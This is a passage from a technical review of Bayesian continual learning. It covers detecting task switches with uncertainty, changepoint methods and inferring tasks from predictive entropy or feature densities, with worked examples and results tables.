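The ambiguous image scores far higher than the unfamiliar one, so $\ell$ can separate them. Predictive entropy could be high for both.

However, the predictions return to the prior only if the new images activate features in new combinations. Suppose a network has two features, and the training images activate only the first. The first feature's weight then has the posterior $\mathcal N(1,\,0.1)$, while the second feature's weight stays at the prior. For an image that activates only the second feature, $\ell$ is zero. But if an image activates only the first feature, ten times as strongly as the training images do, $\ell$ is 4.8, the same as for a training image, even though the new image is far from all the training images.

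To detect a switch, the method computes $\ell$ for every image in the new batch and compares these values with those of the previous batch. It uses Welch's t-test, which allows the two batches to have different variances:

$$t=\frac{\bar\ell_{\text{old}}-\bar\ell_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{old}}^2/b_{\text{old}}+s_{\text{new}}^2/b_{\text{new}}}}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is a batch's average score, $s$ its standard deviation and $b$ the number of images. The paper misstates the direction of the test by requiring the mean of the old scores to be smaller than the mean of the old scores. The new batch must have the smaller mean, since predictions on unfamiliar images are closer to the prior. Changing only the second "old" to "new" would reverse the test, making it trigger when the images became more familiar. In the correct direction, normal learning within a task shouldn't trigger the test, because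 training moves the predictions away from the prior, which raises $\ell$.

For tasks with more than two classes, the network has a separate function for each class, and Titsias and colleagues run one test per function. On Permuted MNIST, they got the most robust results by testing the logarithm of $\ell$ and using the largest $t$ across the classes. After detecting a switch, the method stores a summary of the old task, adds new output weights and skips the test for ten updates.

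### Thresholds, batch size and false alarms

Titsias and colleagues tested thresholds for $t$ from 4 to 8 on three benchmarks. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Benchmark and measure | Threshold 4 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 6 | Threshold 7 | Threshold 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, precision | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Split MNIST, recall | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
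| Split MNIST, F1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Permuted MNIST, precision | 43% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Permuted MNIST, recall | 98% | 94% | 91% | 91% | 86% |
| Permuted MNIST, F1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Omniglot, precision | 13% | 71% | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| Omniglot, recall | 90% | 75% | 59% | 46% | 32% |
| Omniglot, F1 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

A threshold of 5 works well on both MNIST benchmarks. The result on Split MNIST is perfect, which is encouraging because its tasks resemble one another, although each run has only four switches. A threshold of 5 also gives the best F1 score on Omniglot, where each alphabet is a task. On that benchmark, a threshold of 4 produces nearly seven false alarms for every correct detection, and a threshold of 8 misses two thirds of the switches.

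Chance could explain most of the false alarms on Omniglot. With batches of 32 images, random variation alone pushes $t$ above 4 about once in 11,000 tests. An alphabet has about 32 characters on average, and Titsias and colleagues trained for 2,500 updates per alphabet in their main experiments. If they did the same here and tested each character once per update, they ran about 80,000 tests per alphabet. Chance would then produce about seven false alarms per alphabet, close to the six or so implied by the reported precision and recall. At a threshold of 5, the same calculation gives 0.2, and the reported figures imply 0.3. Split MNIST has only one function to test, so it should have far fewer false alarms, and it does. A good threshold therefore depends on how many tests the detector runs between switches.

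Titsias and colleagues attribute the weaker results on Omniglot to its small batches. The MNIST experiments used at least 100 images per batch. If the average score falls by one standard deviation at a task switch, the expected $t$ for batches of size $b$ is $\sqrt{b/2}$, which is 4.0 for batches of 32 and 7.1 for batches of 100. A threshold of 5 would usually miss the switch with batches of 32 but detect it with batches of 100.

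One suggested improvement is to compare the new batch with the last ten batches instead of only one, which would raise $t$ from 4.0 to 5.4 in this example. Adding more old batches could raise it only to 5.7, because the noise in the new batch would remain. A larger new batch would reduce that noise, but it would take longer to fill and so delay detection.

### Uncertainty or training loss as the signal

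The training loss also rises when a new task arrives, so it's a natural alternative to uncertainty. Henning and colleagues compared the two on ten Permuted MNIST tasks, training for 5,000 updates on each. They used predictive entropy as the uncertainty score and looked at each signal over a window of ten updates. They paused detection for 1,000 updates after each alarm because both signals stay high early in a new task.

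Predictive uncertainty and the loss could each detect every task switch without a false alarm. The thresholds that achieved this covered 65.8% of the signal's range for uncertainty and 14.1% for the loss. A user who has to guess the threshold in advance would therefore be more likely to succeed with uncertainty, which also doesn't require labels.

This advantage may not hold for similar tasks, and Henning and colleagues note that the inputs must be sufficiently distinct. If a network gives a digit from a new class a 99.97% probability of belonging to an old class, the entropy is close to zero and doesn't reveal the switch. The loss does reveal it, because the correct class has a probability of at most 0.03%, which makes the loss at least 8 nats.

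Without a pause after each alarm, a task that leaves the network uncertain for hundreds of updates could trigger repeated alarms. But a detector that pauses for 1,000 updates misses any task that begins and ends within them. If the network is uncertain about only the first batch of a new task, averaging over a ten-update window reduces the spike in uncertainty to a tenth of its height.

### Gradual changes and mixed batches

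All these detectors rely on a sudden change. Suppose the average uncertainty rises by 0.2 nats from one task to the next, and the detector uses a running average with $\alpha=0.1$. An abrupt switch produces a gap of 0.2 between the new batch and the running average. If the same rise is spread evenly over 200 batches, uncertainty rises by 0.001 per batch and the gap never exceeds $0.001/0.1=0.01$. Training would reduce the gap further, because the network learns the new data as they arrive.

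Gradual change is an even bigger problem for the comparison between consecutive batches. Suppose batches contain 100 images, and the new task's average $\ell$ is two standard deviations lower than the old task's. An abrupt switch gives an expected $t$ of 14. If the share of new images instead grows by five percentage points per batch, the expected $t$ stays below 1 throughout the transition, and the detector will probably miss the switch. Titsias and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't apply to a continuum of tasks, or to tasks that change only the labels.

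A single mixed batch is less of a problem. In the same example, a batch with 30% new images gives a $t$ of about 3.6, too low for a threshold of 5. The next batch contains only new images and gives a $t$ of about 8 compared with the mixed batch, so the detector finds the switch one batch late.

Mixed batches are normal in some benchmarks. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) uses a setting called Si-Blurry, in which tasks shift gradually and some classes appear in several of them. The network sees each example only once and is never told which classes belong to the current task. Such a stream may have no single boundary for a detector to find.

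### Returning tasks

A stream can also return to an old task. If a VGR network remembers all its tasks, its uncertainty should stay low at the return, so the running-average rule does not detect the switch. This is correct if the aim is to find only new tasks, but it can still cause forgetting. Suppose the stream goes from task 1 to task 2 and back to task 1. VGR should train a generator for task 2 when task 2 ends, but it doesn't because the rule missed the switch. The network then continues training on task 1 without generated examples of task 2.

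The Gaussian process test has the opposite weakness. It uses only the current task's output weights, whose posterior comes from that task's data. When task 1 returns after task 2, its images may look new, so the method would treat them as a third task. It would store a summary of task 2 but also create a second set of output weights for task 1. To avoid this, the system would have to compare the batch with every stored task before creating a new one, which amounts to task inference on a whole batch.

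### Changepoint methods that use labels

Labels allow a detector to find a switch even when the inputs stay the same. Bayesian online changepoint detection, which Adams and MacKay introduced in 2007, does this by keeping a probability for every possible run length, the number of recent examples that belong to the current task. In *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks*, Harrison, Sharma and colleagues (2019) combine it with meta-learning, which trains a model on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Their method, MOCA, updates the probability $b_t(r)$ of run length $r$ after each label:

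$$b_t(r\mid x_t,y_t)\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid x_t,\text{last } r \text{ examples})\;b_t(r)$$

$$b_{t+1}(0)=\lambda,\qquad b_{t+1}(r+1)=(1-\lambda)\,b_t(r\mid x_t,y_t)$$

The hazard rate $\lambda$ is the probability of a task switch at each step. If the model also describes the inputs, MOCA can update the run lengths once before it receives the label.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1% and the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the old task continuing. The old task's model gave the next label a probability of 1%, while a model without any data from the new task gives each of the two classes 50%. The probability of a switch rises from 1% to 34%, and a second such label raises it to 96%. If the old task's model instead gave the second label a probability of 99%, the probability of a switch falls to 21%. MOCA can thus accumulate evidence over several examples and recover from one mislabelled example,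 without a fixed alarm threshold.

Harrison and colleagues tested MOCA on sine waves whose amplitude and phase changed at unknown times. It usually detected a switch after one example, unless that example also fitted the previous wave. On coloured digits, it often detected a new task from the change of colour, before receiving the label. Detection was harder in a decision problem where only a few situations showed whether the rewards had changed. When switches were frequent in this problem, MOCA did no better than methods that use a fixed number of recent examples.

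These results depend on earlier training on similar tasks, which gives MOCA a rough model of what a new task will look like. Its computation per step also grows with the number of run lengths it tracks. MOCA assumes that each new task is drawn independently, and the paper leaves reusing knowledge about returning tasks to future work.

Li, Boyd and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning*, consider only two possibilities for each batch. If nothing has changed, the previous posterior becomes the next prior, as in VCL. After a change, the method first widens the posterior by dividing its variance by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. It then compares how well the two priors predict the new batch:

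$$P(\text{change})=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\ln\frac{p(\text{batch}\mid\text{wider prior})}{p(\text{batch}\mid\text{old posterior})}+\xi_0\right)$$

Here $\xi_0$ expresses how likely a change was beforehand, and the sigmoid function turns the sum into a probability. In supervised learning, the comparison uses the labels, which the method predicts from the inputs. For neural networks, the method replaces the two exact probabilities with variational estimates.

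The choice of $\beta$ affects which changes the method finds. In a one-dimensional case where the old posterior and the new batch are equally precise and $\xi_0$ is zero, a $\beta$ of 2/3 favours a change once the batch average is 1.06 standard deviations from its predicted value, while a $\beta$ of 0.1 requires 1.44. A smaller $\beta$ widens the prior, which spreads its probability over more values and leaves less for small deviations. Consistent with this, larger values of $\beta$ led to more detected changes in a test by Li and colleagues on the movements of basketball players.

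One noisy batch may not be enough to decide whether the task has changed, so the full method, variational beam search, tracks several possible histories of changes in parallel and can later switch to one that initially seemed less likely. At step 23 of one simulation, a history with two changes became more probable than a history with one.

The following table compares its predictions with those of three other methods. Bayesian forgetting widens the posterior by a constant factor at every step, and the errors are in hundredths:

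| Method | Accuracy on transformed CIFAR-10 | Error on gas sensors | Error on electricity prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational beam search, six histories | 69.2% | 10.53 | 7.28 |
| Bayesian forgetting | 69.8% | 11.40 | 13.37 |
| Bayesian online changepoint detection, six histories | 65.6% | 24.34 | 12.49 |
| VCL | 66.7% | 24.90 | 16.59 |

The benefit over constant forgetting was clearest on electricity prices. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, all the images were rotated, shifted and rescaled every few batches, and Li and colleagues suspect that constant forgetting did well because these changes came at fairly regular intervals. Following six histories instead of one raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only one percentage point, about the size of the reported uncertainty.

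These numbers measure how well the methods predict changing data, not how accurately they locate the boundaries. Li and colleagues want the model to discard outdated information. A continual learner that must remember old tasks could use their test to detect changes, but it would need another way to protect what it has learned.

Changepoint methods also differ in the kind of change they can handle. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) shows that many of them share a structure that combines a predictive model, a variable that tracks change (such as the run length) and a rule that turns this variable into a prior over the weights. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) reports that most existing methods assume either abrupt changes or gradual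 drift, and introduces one that handles both.

### Methods without task boundaries in 2025 and 2026

Adel reports that most Bayesian continual learning methods still need task identities, at least during training. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly finds that most methods in its field assume clearly separated tasks, although an agent's environment may change continuously.

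Recent detectors often use signals other than Bayesian uncertainty. *Neural-Collapse-guided Task-Free Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes Online-LoRA, which adapts a large pretrained image model with small added modules and detects shifts from changes in the loss landscape (how the loss varies with the weights). Other methods add a new component to the model when the existing ones give an example a low likelihood. *LargeMonitor* (2026) argues that such signals show only that the data have changed, not why. It uses large pretrained models to diagnose the kind of change so that the learner can respond to it. Predictive uncertainty has the same limitation, since a new class and a faulty camera could both increase it.

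*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no decision with three options. Its method, FiUni, compares each batch with stored subspaces (sets of directions in the model's parameter space that reflect how similar tasks are), then reuses a subspace, expands it or creates a new one. In a stream of language tasks with up to 1,000 examples each, FiUni usually reused or slightly expanded a subspace when the next task was related, and created a new one for some of the more distinct tasks. It also expanded a subspace midway through one task when the data became more varied.

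FiUni's decisions therefore don't always match the task boundaries people have defined. Under the precision and recall measures used to evaluate the Gaussian process test, expanding within a task would count as a false alarm, and reusing a subspace for a related task would count as a miss. Yet both can be sensible if the aim is to learn well without adding unnecessary parameters.

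## Inferring which learned task an input belongs to

If a model keeps a separate posterior for each task, every task but one is unseen for any given posterior. On Split MNIST, for example, only one of the five posteriors, the one for 6 and 7, was trained on images of 7s. If uncertainty reliably marks unseen tasks, that posterior should be the least uncertain about a new image of a 7. A program can therefore infer which task an image belongs to by computing the predictive uncertainty on the image under each posterior and choosing the task with the lowest. The accuracy of these choices tests whether uncertainty separates seen from unseen tasks.

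Task inference compares the scores that different posteriors give the same image, whereas an AUROC compares the scores that one posterior gives different images. Suppose posterior A gives its own images a score of 0.35 and task B's images 0.55, while posterior B gives its own images 0.02 and task A's images 0.15. Each posterior ranks the images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But task A's images score lower under posterior B (0.15) than under posterior A (0.35), so the program assigns every image to task B.

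The correct posterior also has to score better than every other one. If it does so in 90% of the pairwise comparisons, and the comparisons are independent, the program finds the right task for 66% of images when there are five tasks and 39% when there are ten.

The rule always picks a learned task, so the system also needs an absolute threshold on the lowest score to reject images that belong to no learned task. Rejection gets harder as tasks accumulate, because one overconfident posterior is enough to make the system accept an unfamiliar image. If each of ten posteriors has an independent 5% chance of being confident about such an image, the chance that at least one is confident is about 40%.

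### Posterior meta-replay

In 2021, Henning and colleagues introduced posterior meta-replay, a method based on this idea. Storing a full posterior for every task would take a lot of memory, so they instead trained a hypernetwork, a network that generates the parameters of another network. Its input is a task embedding, a short list of learned numbers that identifies the task. Its output $\theta^{(t)}$ describes the distribution over the classifier's weights for task $t$. The hypernetwork produces this output in pieces and reuses its own weights for each piece, so in the image experiments it needed fewer parameters than the classifier had weights.

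Training on a new task changes the hypernetwork, which could distort the posteriors of old tasks. The loss therefore includes a penalty for each of them:

$$\mathcal L^{(t)}=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\beta\sum_{t'<t}D\big(q_{\theta^{(t',*)}}\,\|\,q_{\theta^{(t')}}\big)$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual variational loss on the new data. The second term measures how far each old posterior has moved from the version that a saved copy of the hypernetwork produces, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method replays old posteriors instead of old images. Unlike VCL, it doesn't use the previous task's posterior as the next prior, so no single posterior has to suit all tasks.

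This almost eliminated forgetting. When the task's identity was given, accuracy on Split MNIST was 99.73% right after training on each task and 99.72% at the end of the sequence. Nearly all the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong posterior.

Henning and colleagues compared three kinds of posterior. Point estimates use a single setting of the weights per task, with no uncertainty about them. The Gaussian posterior gives each weight an independent bell curve. The implicit posterior, the most flexible of the three, uses another network to turn random noise into weights, so it can represent dependencies between weights as well as distributions with several peaks.

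### Lowest entropy and highest agreement

For each task, the program draws $K=100$ classifiers from the posterior and runs the image through all of them. With five tasks, this takes 500 passes per image, and with 100 tasks it takes 10,000. The program then applies one of two rules:

$$t_{\text{Ent}}=\arg\min_t H\big(\bar p^{(t)}\big),\qquad t_{\text{Agree}}=\arg\min_t\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathrm{SD}_k\big[p(c\mid x,w^{(t,k)})\big]$$

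The entropy rule picks the task with the lowest predictive entropy. The agreement rule picks the task whose sampled classifiers differ least, as measured by the standard deviation of each class probability, averaged over the $C$ classes. Unlike the entropy rule, it doesn't penalize the correct task when an image is merely ambiguous. The agreement rule doesn't apply to point estimates, which give only one classifier per task.

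Henning and colleagues argue that sound task inference needs a measure of disagreement, but they found that entropy worked best overall. On Split MNIST with the Gaussian posterior, selecting by entropy and selecting by disagreement both reached 71.7%. Mutual information, which also measures disagreement, reached only 46.5%. They take this as a sign that mutual information fails to capture epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar data.

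The formula itself may explain part of the difference. Suppose that under the correct posterior, 80 classifiers give 100/0 and 20 give 95/5. Under a wrong posterior, half give 55/45 and half give 45/55:

| Posterior | Predictive entropy | Standard deviation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct task | 0.056 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Wrong task | 0.693 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Selecting the task by entropy or agreement gives the correct one, but mutual information gives the wrong one because it is more sensitive near 0 and 1 and so penalises a confident posterior for minor disagreements.

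### Results on points in a plane

The clearest evidence for weight uncertainty comes from a toy problem with three tasks. Each task is to separate two clusters of points, and the six clusters are evenly spaced on a circle. The networks trained on ten points per cluster. A prediction counted as correct only if both the inferred task and the class were right, so guessing the task at random would give about 33% accuracy.

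Point estimates reached 44.9% with the entropy rule, although they classified 99.8% of points correctly when given the task. The Gaussian posterior reached 81.1% with entropy and 90.0% with agreement, and the implicit posterior reached 100% with both. Away from its training data, the point-estimate network was confident in some regions and uncertain in others, with no useful pattern. Individual classifiers drawn from a flexible posterior were often overconfident too, but in different places, so their average was uncertain.

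However, the hypernetwork accounts for part of this difference. When Henning and colleagues trained a separate network for each task, point estimates reached 70.9% and the Gaussian posterior 85.1%. Weight uncertainty still helped, but by 14 percentage points instead of 36.

### Results on digits and photographs

The results on images are much less impressive. This table uses the entropy rule and fully connected networks with two layers of 400 units for Split MNIST. Split CIFAR-10 consists of five tasks with two classes of photographs each:

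| Method | Split MNIST, task given | Split MNIST, task inferred | Split CIFAR-10, task given | Split CIFAR-10, task inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCL, one head per task | 96.5% | 58.8% | 61.1% | 16.0% |
| Point estimates | 99.7% | 70.9% | 93.8% | 54.8% |
| Gaussian posterior | 99.7% | 71.7% | 95.4% | 61.9% |
| Implicit posterior | 99.8% | 71.9% | 92.8% | 52.0% |
| Gaussian, batches of 100 images | 99.7% | 99.7% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
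| Gaussian, trained on stored examples | 98.5% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 64.8% |

On Split MNIST, the Gaussian posterior identified the right task for about 72% of images, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. For the rest, a posterior that had never been trained on the digit gave the least uncertain prediction.

Weight uncertainty made almost no difference here. The Gaussian posterior beat point estimates by 0.85 percentage points, less than the standard error of the difference (about 1.1 points). With smaller layers of 100 units, its advantage was clearer, at 70.1% against 63.4%. The gap was wider on Permuted MNIST, at 89.9% against 75.8% for ten tasks with the same small network, and 85.8% against 70.1% for 100 tasks with a larger one. This fits the earlier finding that pixel-shuffled digits are easy to recognise as unfamiliar.

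The supplementary results suggest that some of the wrong networks were extremely confident. With two classes per task, the lowest entropy and the highest class probability should always pick the same task, because entropy falls as the larger probability rises. The two rules performed equally well on Split CIFAR-10, but with point estimates on Split MNIST, the probability rule reached only 56.6%, against 70.9% for entropy.

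Rounding is the likely cause. Standard 32-bit arithmetic stores a probability as exactly 1 when the other class has less than about 0.00000003, so two tasks can tie on their highest probability even though their entropies differ slightly. If this is right, a network for the wrong task gave one class a probability that rounded to 1 for at least 14% of the images. Entropy can still identify the right task for these images, but a system with only that wrong network would have no usable sign that the digit was new. With the Gaussian posterior, the gap between the two rules was only about 4 points, so weight uncertainty seems to have reduced this extreme overconfidence without improving the choice of task much.

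VCL did worse for a different reason. Its tasks share every layer except the last, and the shared layers have been trained on all the tasks. The sampled networks therefore tend to compute similar features for inputs from any learned task, so their disagreement comes mainly from the separate heads. On Split CIFAR-10, VCL chose the correct head less often than random guessing would have.

### Separately trained posteriors

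The low accuracy could come from squeezing five posteriors into one hypernetwork. To test this, Henning and colleagues also trained an independent network for each task, which rules out both forgetting and interference:

| Benchmark and network | Hypernetwork, point estimates | Hypernetwork, Gaussian | Separate, point estimates | Separate, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, fully connected | 70.9% | 71.7% | 70.4% | 68.4% |
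| Split MNIST, convolutional | 72.3% | 74.1% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 54.8% | 61.9% | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Split CIFAR-100, ten tasks | 40.4% | 42.4% | 50.8% | 38.9% |

With fully connected networks, training a separate posterior for each task didn't improve task inference. Each posterior is trained on only two digits, and nothing in that training requires it to be uncertain about the other eight, so perfect memory of every task does not correct the problem. Henning and colleagues conclude that the limits on task inference come from uncertainty-based detection in general, not from their continual learning method.

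The convolutional results weaken that conclusion. Separate convolutional networks did at least 11 percentage points better than those from the hypernetwork, so sharing hurt performance in that case. The type of network also mattered far more than weight uncertainty, since separate point estimates and Gaussian posteriors both reached 85.5%. One possible reason is the prior over predictions that a network's architecture implies.

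On Split CIFAR-100 (last row), separate Gaussian posteriors did much worse than separate point estimates, probably because training often failed on at least one of the ten tasks. Across all four rows, weight uncertainty helped separately trained networks only on Split CIFAR-10, by 2.7 points, which is about twice the standard error of the difference. Some of the advantage in the hypernetwork experiments may therefore come from poor point estimates rather than especially informative posteriors.

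### Inferring the task from a batch

If 100 images all come from the same task, the system can combine their scores and choose one task for the whole batch. With the Gaussian posterior, this made task inference perfect on Split MNIST and raised accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 from 61.9% to 92.9%. Accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 was 95.4% when the task was given, and the 2.5-point gap is equivalent to assigning two or three batches out of 100 to the wrong task.

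Batches help when the correct posterior has a small but consistent advantage, because random variation between images averages out. They make task inference less accurate when a wrong posterior has the advantage. In the example with posteriors A and B, every batch from task A would go to B, regardless of size.

The results show that uncertainty contains information about the task even when it is unreliable for a single image. Henning and colleagues compare the procedure to looking at one object from several perspectives. The procedure doesn't help a system that receives isolated images from different tasks. An earlier Bayesian method, CBLN, relied on batches of 200 images in all its experiments, so its task inference results are not comparable with results from single images.

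### Training on examples from other tasks

Henning and colleagues also tried training each posterior to make uncertain predictions on the other tasks. They stored 100 images per task and, after the last task, briefly retrained every posterior with correct labels for its own task's images and either evenly split or random labels for the rest. This raised accuracy with the entropy rule from 71.7% to 90.8% on Split MNIST, but only from 61.9% to 64.8% on Split CIFAR-10, where accuracy when the task was given fell by about 3 points. The researchers suspect that 100 images are too few to represent the variety within a CIFAR-10 task.

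The same training reduced the agreement rule's accuracy on Split MNIST to 59.7%. If the training works, all the classifiers for a wrong task give probabilities near 50/50, so their entropy is high but they agree. The classifiers for the correct task may differ slightly more, and the rule then rejects that task. The training uses images from other tasks as data with ambiguous labels, which turns epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty.

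The higher accuracy is weaker evidence that Bayesian uncertainty can recognise new tasks, because the posteriors have trained on images from the tasks on which they should be uncertain. The improvement on Split MNIST also did not depend on the Bayesian approach. An ordinary network that replayed 100 stored images per task while learning reached 88.9%, though it reached only 41.4% on Split CIFAR-10.

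### Inferring the task from feature densities

Mehta and colleagues infer the task from where an image lies among the training data instead of from uncertain predictions. They run the image through the first layer of the network, using the weights for the first task, to get a list of features $\phi(x)$. These weights remain available throughout training, so the method can compute comparable features for each new task. It stores their mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$, along with the number of training images $N_t$, and later chooses

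$$\hat t=\arg\min_t\Big[\tfrac12\ln|\Sigma_t|-\ln N_t+\tfrac12(\phi(x)-\mu_t)^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_t)\Big]$$

The last term is the input's squared distance from the task's average features, adjusted for how much those features normally vary. The first two terms account for the spread and size of each task. This amounts to applying Bayes' rule with one bell-shaped distribution per task, and it doesn't require sampling networks or storing images.

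It identified the correct task for 92.6% of images on Split MNIST and 99.98% on Permuted MNIST, but only 43.6% on Split CIFAR-10. Henning and colleagues' Gaussian posterior did worse on Split MNIST, at about 72%, and better on Split CIFAR-10, at 61.9% or more, although the comparison is rough because the two papers used different networks. The ranking may have reversed because simple strokes distinguish many digits, whereas the edges and colours that a first layer detects are common to photographs of very different objects. A more complex density model did no better on CIFAR-10. Mehta and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a type of generative network, for each task, and it identified the right task for only 41% of images.

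Like the entropy rule, the formula always assigns an input to a learned task. Suppose two equally large tasks have a single feature, with variance 1 in both and means of 0 and 4. If an image has a feature value of 20, Bayes' rule gives the second task a probability of almost 1, although the image lies 16 standard deviations from that task's mean. A system could reject the image with a threshold on this distance, but not with one on the task probability.

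### One shared head instead of task inference

Ebrahimi, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks*, state that their model doesn't necessarily need task information at test time. Their method uses uncertainty about the weights rather than about the predictions. It makes each weight's learning rate proportional to that weight's standard deviation, so later tasks mainly change the weights that earlier tasks left uncertain.

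To work without task labels, they replace the separate heads with a single head that covers the classes of all tasks. For a sequence of eight datasets, this head has 293 outputs. The network picks one of these classes and never infers the task from uncertainty. It reached 76.8% on this sequence, compared with 84.0% for separate heads with the task given. The claim is correct, but the experiment does not test whether predictive uncertainty can identify a task.

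Their 98.7% on Split MNIST should also be interpreted cautiously. The table's caption describes five tasks, but the text and a matching result elsewhere in the paper indicate only two. Sequential training without protection against forgetting reached 98.1% in the same test. A network that had forgotten the first of two tasks would normally score about 50%, so this version of the benchmark was probably unusually easy.

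### Task inference in 2025 and 2026

Continual learning now often starts from a large pretrained model and adds small trainable modules for new tasks. This has reduced the problem of forgetting, but not that of task inference. In *Task-Anchored Representation Shaping for Pre-Trained Model-Based Continual Learning*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of existing methods stays nearly flat as tasks accumulate if the methods are told which task each input belongs to. When they have to infer the task, the rate at which they do so correctly drops sharply and ends up close to their overall accuracy. Xu, Yi and colleagues call task inference a major bottleneck, much as Henning and colleagues did five years earlier.

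One reason is that benchmarks usually assign classes to tasks at random. If wolves belong to task 1 and huskies to task 7, inferring the task requires telling the two animals apart. A model that is told the task doesn't have to do this, so part of the gap comes from an easier classification problem, not just poor task inference. Xu and colleagues avoid committing to one task. Their module compares the image's features with stored features from every task, combines the relevant ones and uses the result to adjust the image's features before classification. This improved existing methods by up to 5.05 percentage points.

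Some recent methods still use the lowest-entropy rule, but without a distribution over the weights. In *One Adapter, Many Tasks*, Fu, Lou and Yu (2026) attach ordinary linear classifiers to a frozen image model and choose the task whose class probabilities have the lowest entropy. This choice is used only to adjust the features. A final classifier then selects from all the classes, so the answer can still be correct when the chosen task is wrong. They tested the method on sequences of up to 200 tasks. *Representation Calibration and Uncertainty Guidance for Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) uses entropy to choose among image encoders adapted to different tasks. The rationale is that an image is out-of-distribution for all but one of the encoders.

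Entropy is harder to compare when tasks have different numbers of classes. Suppose the correct task has 20 classes, and its classifier gives the correct class a probability of 80% and spreads the rest evenly. The entropy is then 1.09 nats. A two-class task has an entropy of at most 0.693, so choosing the task with the lowest entropy would select it over the correct task even if its classifier gave each class 50%. Dividing each entropy by its maximum would fix this example, giving 0.36 for the correct task and 1 for the two-class task.

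Other recent systems learn to recognise the task directly. *CARL-CXR* (2026), a method for chest X-rays, trains a selector on features adapted to each task and tests choosing the task with the lowest entropy only as an alternative. *MergeSlide* (2025) compares microscope images of tissue with text descriptions of the tasks and chooses the most similar. For language models, *CRAFT* (2026) trains linear classifiers on the model's internal features, using stored prompts from every task. It averages their predictions over several prompts from the same test task, so, like batch-wise inference with Bayesian posteriors, it assumes that inputs arrive in groups from a single task.

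## When the Bayesian posterior does not become uncertain on new inputs

VCL forgets because it approximates the posterior, so better inference should reduce its false alarms on old tasks, but may not make a network uncertain about unseen tasks. D'Angelo and Henning argue that even the exact posterior of a neural network can be confident on new inputs, because its uncertainty there depends on the prior and the architecture.

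### Data that settle every prediction at once

Their argument starts with a model class of only two functions, where training data from one region can determine predictions everywhere. Suppose the functions are $g(x)=x$ and $h(x)=x+1$, and both are equally likely beforehand. The true function is $g$, observed only at inputs between 0 and 1 with a noise variance of 1. Each observation favours $g$ by half a nat on average, so after 20 observations the odds are typically about 22,000 to 1. The variance of the function value falls from 0.25 to about 0.00005 at both $x=0.5$ and $x=1000$.

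Although a neural network can represent vastly more functions than this, its predictions may still disagree little on new inputs if the prior correlates function values at distant inputs. Data about one input then also reduce the uncertainty about the other.

### How the kernel determines uncertainty

Very wide networks allow researchers to study this without approximation error. With a suitably scaled prior, a Bayesian network approaches a Gaussian process as its layers get wider, and regression with a Gaussian process has an exact solution. The solution depends on the kernel $k(x,x')$, the prior covariance between the function values at $x$ and $x'$. After training on the inputs $X$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the function value at $x$ is

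$$v(x)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,[K+\sigma^2 I]^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. With a single observation at $x_1$, the formula becomes

$$v(x)=k(x,x)-\frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}$$

The table compares three models after a single observation at $x=2$ with noise variance 1. The linear model is $f(x)=wx$, where $w$ has prior variance 1, so $k(x,x')=xx'$. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel with length scale 1 is $k(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, which also has prior variance 1. The last column is for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Its weight and bias variances are 1.

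| Input | Linear model | RBF kernel | Wide ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (observed) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| −2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 3.18 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 1.00 | 21.8 |

The linear model is exactly as certain at −2 as at the observed input, because the slope is its only unknown. It is completely certain at 0 even without data, since every line through the origin has the value 0 there.

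With the RBF kernel, variance is lowest at the observation and returns to 1 away from it. D'Angelo and Henning explain this by rewriting the variance as

$$v(x)=k(x,x)-\sum_i\beta_i(x)\,k(x,x_i)$$

For the RBF kernel, $k(x,x)$ is constant and each $k(x,x_i)$ is a bump centred on the training input $x_i$. The sum of these bumps resembles kernel density estimation, which places a bump on every example to estimate how common different inputs are. The variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, so it can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

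The ReLU network does become uncertain at −2 and 10, but its variance is lowest near 1.2, where it has no data. The density interpretation fails here for two reasons. First, the prior variance isn't constant, rising from 1.5 at 0 to 51.5 at 10. Second, the covariance doesn't shrink with distance, since it is 11.6 between the inputs 2 and 10 but only 3.5 between 2 and itself. If seen inputs clustered around 2 and unseen ones around 1, the network's variance would tend to be higher on the seen inputs.

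### Evidence from toy data and Split MNIST
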